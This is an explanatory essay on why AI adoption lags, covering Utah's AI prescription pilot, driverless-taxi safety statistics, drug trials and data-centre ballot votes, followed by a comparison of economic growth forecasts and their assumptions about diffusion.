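Utah's medical board asked for a halt to the state's AI prescription program in April, but officials refused, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). One critic in that report warned that a rushed rollout could damage public trust. Some of the medicines require blood tests, and medical researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system has access to the results, which it would need to alert a doctor to a worrying one.

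In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for mild acne, limited to creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms at the start, with two doctors approving each prescription, but less frequent reviews later.

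The state says a company can apply to leave the first stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. A serious failure puts doctors back in charge of every prescription. Because progress depends on results, a better AI could move through the stages sooner.

But no AI can produce the evidence without patients. If 250 renewals pass without a dangerous error, one can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent (3 divided by 250). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 renewals without such an error, or nearly a year at Doctronic's average of 257 requests a month. The wait depends on the number of patients rather than the speed of the software.

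Utah's approval may not settle the legal question either. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill pilot. A company planning to expand to other states is relying on the FDA to keep that position.

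### Driverless taxis

Fatal car crashes are rare, so proving that driverless cars cause fewer of them takes a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and 2,500 cars would need six months. Spending on more cars can shorten the wait, but somebody has to allow them on the road before they have been proven safe.

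Companies have dealt with this by starting in a few places. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It opened to everyone in San Francisco next, in June 2024. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed within a year, and Waymo has added other cities since. The faster expansion after San Francisco suggests that Waymo could reuse much of its early work.

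Local rules also affected the order of the rollout. Arizona imposed few requirements on the companies, while California required permits from two agencies. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, and cite continued resistance to them as an example of people protecting the status quo for its own sake. The accident was still a reasonable ground for stopping Cruise, because other companies' safety records are not evidence that Cruise's cars were safe.

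### Clinical trials

Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, then spent eleven months testing it and getting it authorised, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days.

The delay was short by the standards of medicine because governments spent heavily and changed the order of the work. The American government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so manufacturing and testing overlapped. The main trial enrolled about 30,000 people and produced its result after 196 of them had fallen ill. That took only a few months because the virus was spreading fast. For a rare or slow disease, a trial of the same size could take years. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose, a wait that more money could not shorten.

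AI could still speed up medicine indirectly. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better drug design raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. AI could also find suitable patients sooner and prepare the paperwork. Computer simulation could replace some tests, but regulators would first need evidence that it predicts the results of real trials.

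Regulators can also accept earlier evidence, such as a tumour shrinking rather than patients living longer. This saves years but sometimes lets through drugs that do not help. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application and within six for drugs it considers a priority, so some of the longer review comes from limited staff and attention.

### Votes against data centres

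On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres won nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

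Votes of this kind tend to happen where opposition is already strong, so the results don't measure national opinion. Companies can also build elsewhere, but suitable sites need power, land and water, and each refusal may push a project towards a place with a weaker grid and a longer wait. Developers could win more consent by paying for grid upgrades or using less water. AI could help them plan these measures, but residents might still say no, because the people who live with a data centre's drawbacks often get little of the benefit.

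### Which delays are worth keeping

A delay protects people if it produces information about harm or gives those affected a chance to object. The doctors' checks in Utah, the safety follow-up in a vaccine trial and a town's vote each do at least one of these. An application that sits unread for four months does neither, and the old freight-rate rules that slowed container shipping didn't either.

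| Step | Time that nothing removes | Time that money or priority could cut | Time set by rules or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | Construction and installing equipment | Shortages of skilled workers and machines | Permits |
| Power line | A few years of construction | Queues for parts | Often most of the total |
| AI prescribing | Seeing how real patients fare | Recruiting more patients | Number of cases that doctors must check |
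| Driverless taxi | Miles on real roads | A larger fleet | City and state permits |
| New drug | The course of the disease | Larger trials, and making doses early | Evidence required, and time to review it |

Rules often require some steps for protection and others only out of habit. A transmission line needs an environmental review, but several agencies don't need to request the same facts one after another. AI could prepare one set of documents for all of them and flag objections while the route is still easy to change. It could do the same for drug applications, but if they become so easy to write that an agency receives ten times as many, the agency may end up slower unless it uses AI to read them.

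Such indirect savings could matter more than speeding up decisions further. In the earlier example of a 30-year lag, half of it decision work, making decisions 100 times as fast instead of ten times saved only another 1.4 years. Cutting the other 15 years by a third through better planning, simulation and paperwork would save five years.

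## Growth models and forecasts that depend on the speed of diffusion

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth, most of them covering about ten years. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, and they also make very different assumptions about how soon people will use it.

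### One formula, two answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* used the same formula to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), but their forecasts differed by a factor of ten.

The reasoning behind the formula is simple. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.2 percent less. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives

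TFP gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs.

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The second input is the share of those tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years. The figures below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for trying out the formula.

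| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

The second input comes closest to measuring diffusion. If Acemoglu had used 50 percent for it instead of 23, his forecast would have been 1.4 percent, still about a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's. On a logarithmic scale, where the inputs' contributions add up, this input accounts for a third of the gap between the two forecasts and the exposed share for almost half.

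Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from research on where it would be profitable to automate tasks with computer vision, software that interprets images. That research did not estimate how fast offices would adopt chatbots. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for Europe and a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, use the same figure. Because these low forecasts share an input, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

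In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the Penn Wharton forecast, Arnon treats 23 percent as the share that firms will eventually automate. He then multiplies the gain by an adoption rate that rises over time, based on the history of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers used such a technology ten years after its first mass-market product, and adoption then slowed sharply.

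On this path, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. It raises the level of TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Faster adoption would bring the gain forward without making it much larger. If firms could achieve the full 3.7 percent gain by 2035, AI would add about 0.36 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the decade instead of 0.15.

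Arnon also puts the exposed share at 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same ratings of what AI can do. The raters scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of it. Acemoglu read the score as 50 percent and left those tasks out, while Arnon counted them at 70 percent.

### When the ten years begin

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise annual growth in American output per hour by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. People often compare this with Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points, though the two may cover different decades. Acemoglu's ten years started in 2024, while Goldman's start once businesses have widely adopted AI. Goldman's economists noted that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. If widespread adoption of AI takes until 2035,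 both forecasts could be right.

In a second estimate, Aghion and Bunel calculate that annual productivity growth will be 1.3 percentage points higher from 2024 if AI has the effect that electricity had in Europe in the 1920s. But the 1920s came about four decades after the first power stations, and their estimate doesn't include a similar delay for AI.

A 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek has a similar gap. They multiply a 30 percent productivity gain among cognitive workers by those workers' 60 percent share of the economy to get 18 percent over ten years. This requires all cognitive workers to have the average gain by the end of the decade. If only 40 to 50 percent of them used AI by then, as in Arnon's historical pattern, the gain would be 7 to 9 percent.

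### Tasks that cannot replace each other

The task formula works well for small changes, but for large ones it matters whether people can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) study an economy where people mostly cannot do this. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and still hard to improve.

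Suppose 100 workers make a product that requires one unit of task A and one of task B, and each worker can do one unit of either in a day. They make 50 products a day. If AI makes task A ten times as fast, about nine workers can handle it and about 91 can do task B, so output rises to about 91. If task A took no time, output would be 100, only double the original. But if customers were equally happy with A or B alone, all the workers would switch to A and output would rise tenfold.

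Most real tasks fall between these extremes. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level when AI speeds up half of the economy's tasks.

| Speed-up on half of tasks | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
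| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and AI does half of all tasks, output can at most quadruple, however good AI gets at those tasks. If AI did 90 percent of tasks, output could rise at most a hundredfold. Once AI is good enough at the tasks it already does, extending it to more tasks raises output far more than improving it further on those.

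Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth can stay steady even while machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, but that it explodes if machines can do everything. Charles Jones still expects tasks that are slow to automate to matter. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he thinks AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

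The estimates behind such models come from past data. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that a later model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti relies on more than 40 years of history, while the most important evidence about AI has arrived in the last three to five years. For example, AI could change how the economy produces new ideas, so an equation fitted to the past might no longer hold. This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but it weakens the bottleneck argument less, because that argument holds as long as some essential tasks remain slow.

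### Models in which growth explodes

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against "explosive" growth, about ten times as fast as today's, and found three possible causes.

AI could speed up economic growth in three ways. The first is through increasing returns to scale. An economy with twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much, and it also has more people looking for new ideas, so output can more than double. Human populations don't grow in step with output, but companies could use extra output to build more AI workers. Second, the AI workforce could expand quickly. Third, there could be a large one-off rise in output as AI automates many tasks within a short period.

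The third cause is the assumed speed of diffusion. An eventual eightfold rise in output from automation would mean average growth of about 7 percent a year if it took 30 years, or 23 percent if it took ten. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This makes such growth plausible but is not a forecast of when it would happen.

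In their review, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek similarly conclude that full automation, with machines able to make everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, in the organisation's GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Cunningham also quotes a lower result, 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated, evidently from less favourable settings.

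GATE produces these results with almost no adjustment time. In the model, a single planner sets the whole world's AI investment and always chooses what is best for households in the long run. By that standard, the world should have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly 30 times what Americans now spend in a year on data centres and their equipment. Users can add adjustment costs and delays, but the default settings leave them out.

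GATE's developers do not take its default results literally, and they consider one of them, growth of 23 percent in 2027, extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, who led the work, has said he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The model is more useful as an estimate of what the economy could do if there were no lag.

### Three paths to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion as a separate input, so readers can see how much difference it makes. The paper, from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, describes modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030 and gives no probabilities.

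All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI able to affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks. At that point, people use it for 10 percent of the "instances" of those tasks, where an instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. That share then rises along a logistic curve. The last row of the table shows how long each curve takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
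|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Years for diffusion to go from 10% to 90% | 19 | 9 | 6 |

The modest path is close to the median of 17 years that Greene and colleagues found for digital technologies. The extreme path is faster than the 7.2 years they estimated for the newest technology in their data, even though it assumes fuller use. A technology's final level of use in their data could be low, while Korinek and colleagues assume that people will eventually use AI for every instance of every task it affects. A logistic curve also suits the number of people who use a technology better than how much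 each person uses it.

In simplified form, the TFP gain in this model is 0.6 × the share of tasks affected × the share of instances × the logarithmic gain per instance. For the extreme scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 14 percent. With the same AI but the modest scenario's diffusion, it would be about 5 percent. On a logarithmic scale, diffusion accounts for a little over a third of the difference between the two scenarios, slightly more than each of the other two inputs. That is close to its share of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

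The extreme growth rate depends even more on timing, because most of the 32 percent gain in GDP comes between 2027 and 2030. If the same gain took 20 years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, slightly less than Goldman's forecast.

The result also depends on how quickly companies can build equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 percent, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital. They chose 3 percent because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for the same rise in return, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the path without AI. With unlimited capital, it would be 43 percent above that path.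 New transmission lines take four to eight years, so the 21 percent figure deserves some weight.

In the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model leaves out robots and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs.

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. When the researchers ran the answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, also expects very capable AI and a lag in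 using it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, he expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly. They still consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

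They recommend starting with a forecast of future income and working back to the growth rate it requires. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years, or a hundred times as large in 30, grows by 16.6 percent a year. Since growth would have to build up from today's 2 percent, it would need to exceed these averages in the later years.

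Moll and Imas do not dispute the theory. They show that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion if machines replace labour, because a shortage of workers then no longer holds back output. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
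3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyberattacks destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first assumption is about diffusion, and the second applies the bottleneck argument to consumers. If AI makes legal documents almost free, people won't buy a thousand times as many. They will spend the money they save on something else, perhaps a restaurant meal or a house in a good location, which AI may not make more plentiful.

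The fifth assumption is less necessary than the list suggests. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from general research, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating production could be enough. Research on AI itself may still be essential, because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will keep getting better at each task. Their model also makes the third and fourth assumptions.

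Moll and Imas think AI insiders expect explosive growth partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Adoption inside AI companies has been very fast, so people who work there could easily overestimate the pace elsewhere. Nolan reports that Moll compares this to Germany's 2022 gas crisis, when people in industry also generalized from what they saw around them.

Syverson estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. For growth to reach 4 to 5 percent, AI would have to add 2 or 3 points, which means it would have to spread faster than electricity and computers did or have a much larger effect.

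Moll has also bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed to in August. Moll and Andrew Ho lose if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Two others staked $25,000 each, against a total of $200,000 from Ho. At these odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if fast growth has a 20 percent chance of happening.

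The bet will not show whether the 4 to 5 percent baseline was right. If growth averaged 9 percent from now until 2033, Moll would probably win even though the economy had grown about twice as fast as he thought reasonable. But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, he would narrowly lose in 2030.

### Abilities or diffusion

Cunningham's collection suggests that forecasters who expect more capable AI also tend to assume faster diffusion. The table includes a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. Some figures measure TFP and others measure output per hour or GDP, so only large differences between them matter.

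| Forecast | Effect on growth | Assumption about diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | Firms automate 23% of exposed tasks in ten years |
| Arnon | 0.15 points | Firms eventually automate 23%, at the pace of earlier digital technologies |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points | Firms automate 23% in five years |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 points | Firms automate 50% in ten years |
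| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Widespread adoption has already happened |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of about 18% | Machines replace workers as soon as they can do a task |
| GATE | Growth of about 30% | Almost no adjustment time |

The low forecasts also assume weaker AI. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, points out that the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel effectively assume that AI does not improve. The advances of 2025 and 2026 make that a serious weakness, even if the forecasts are right about diffusion. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, his formula would give a gain of less than 3 percent over the decade even if firms automated every exposed task, so faster adoption alone could not produce rapid growth.

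Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives better evidence on the disagreement because it covers AI's abilities and economic growth separately. Economists expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but GDP to stay close to its historical trend. The survey also covered AI company employees, policy researchers, the general public and people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the median member of every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts expected growth of only about 4 percent.

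These economists, like Moll and Imas, therefore disagree with the explosive models mainly about diffusion and bottlenecks. But AI's abilities are hard to separate from its diffusion. A firm that rejects AI because checking its mistakes costs too much looks like a slow adopter, but it might quickly adopt a more reliable model. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI that affects 30 percent of tasks and does 40 percent of the instances of those tasks has the same effect as AI that affects 60 percent and does 20 percent, so no one could distinguish the two cases using GDP figures alone.

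The pace of diffusion is also fixed in advance in the model. In the model, a larger gain per instance makes AI more valuable but does not lead anyone to adopt it sooner, and AI cannot help firms redesign their work. If AI did speed up its own adoption, improvements in its ability would have a larger effect than the formula implies.

Data on AI use should distinguish the three scenarios sooner than GDP, since most of the difference in GDP appears after 2027. From mid-2026, the share of all work that people do with AI has to grow by about 35 percent a year on the modest path, 85 percent on the substantial path and 140 percent on the extreme one. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, the share of work hours in which Americans used AI grew by a little under 30 percent a year between 2024 and 2026, which is slower than even the modest path requires. But surveys of workers can miss work that AI does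 without them, and ChatGPT's output for large organisations grew far faster, so the true pace may be higher.
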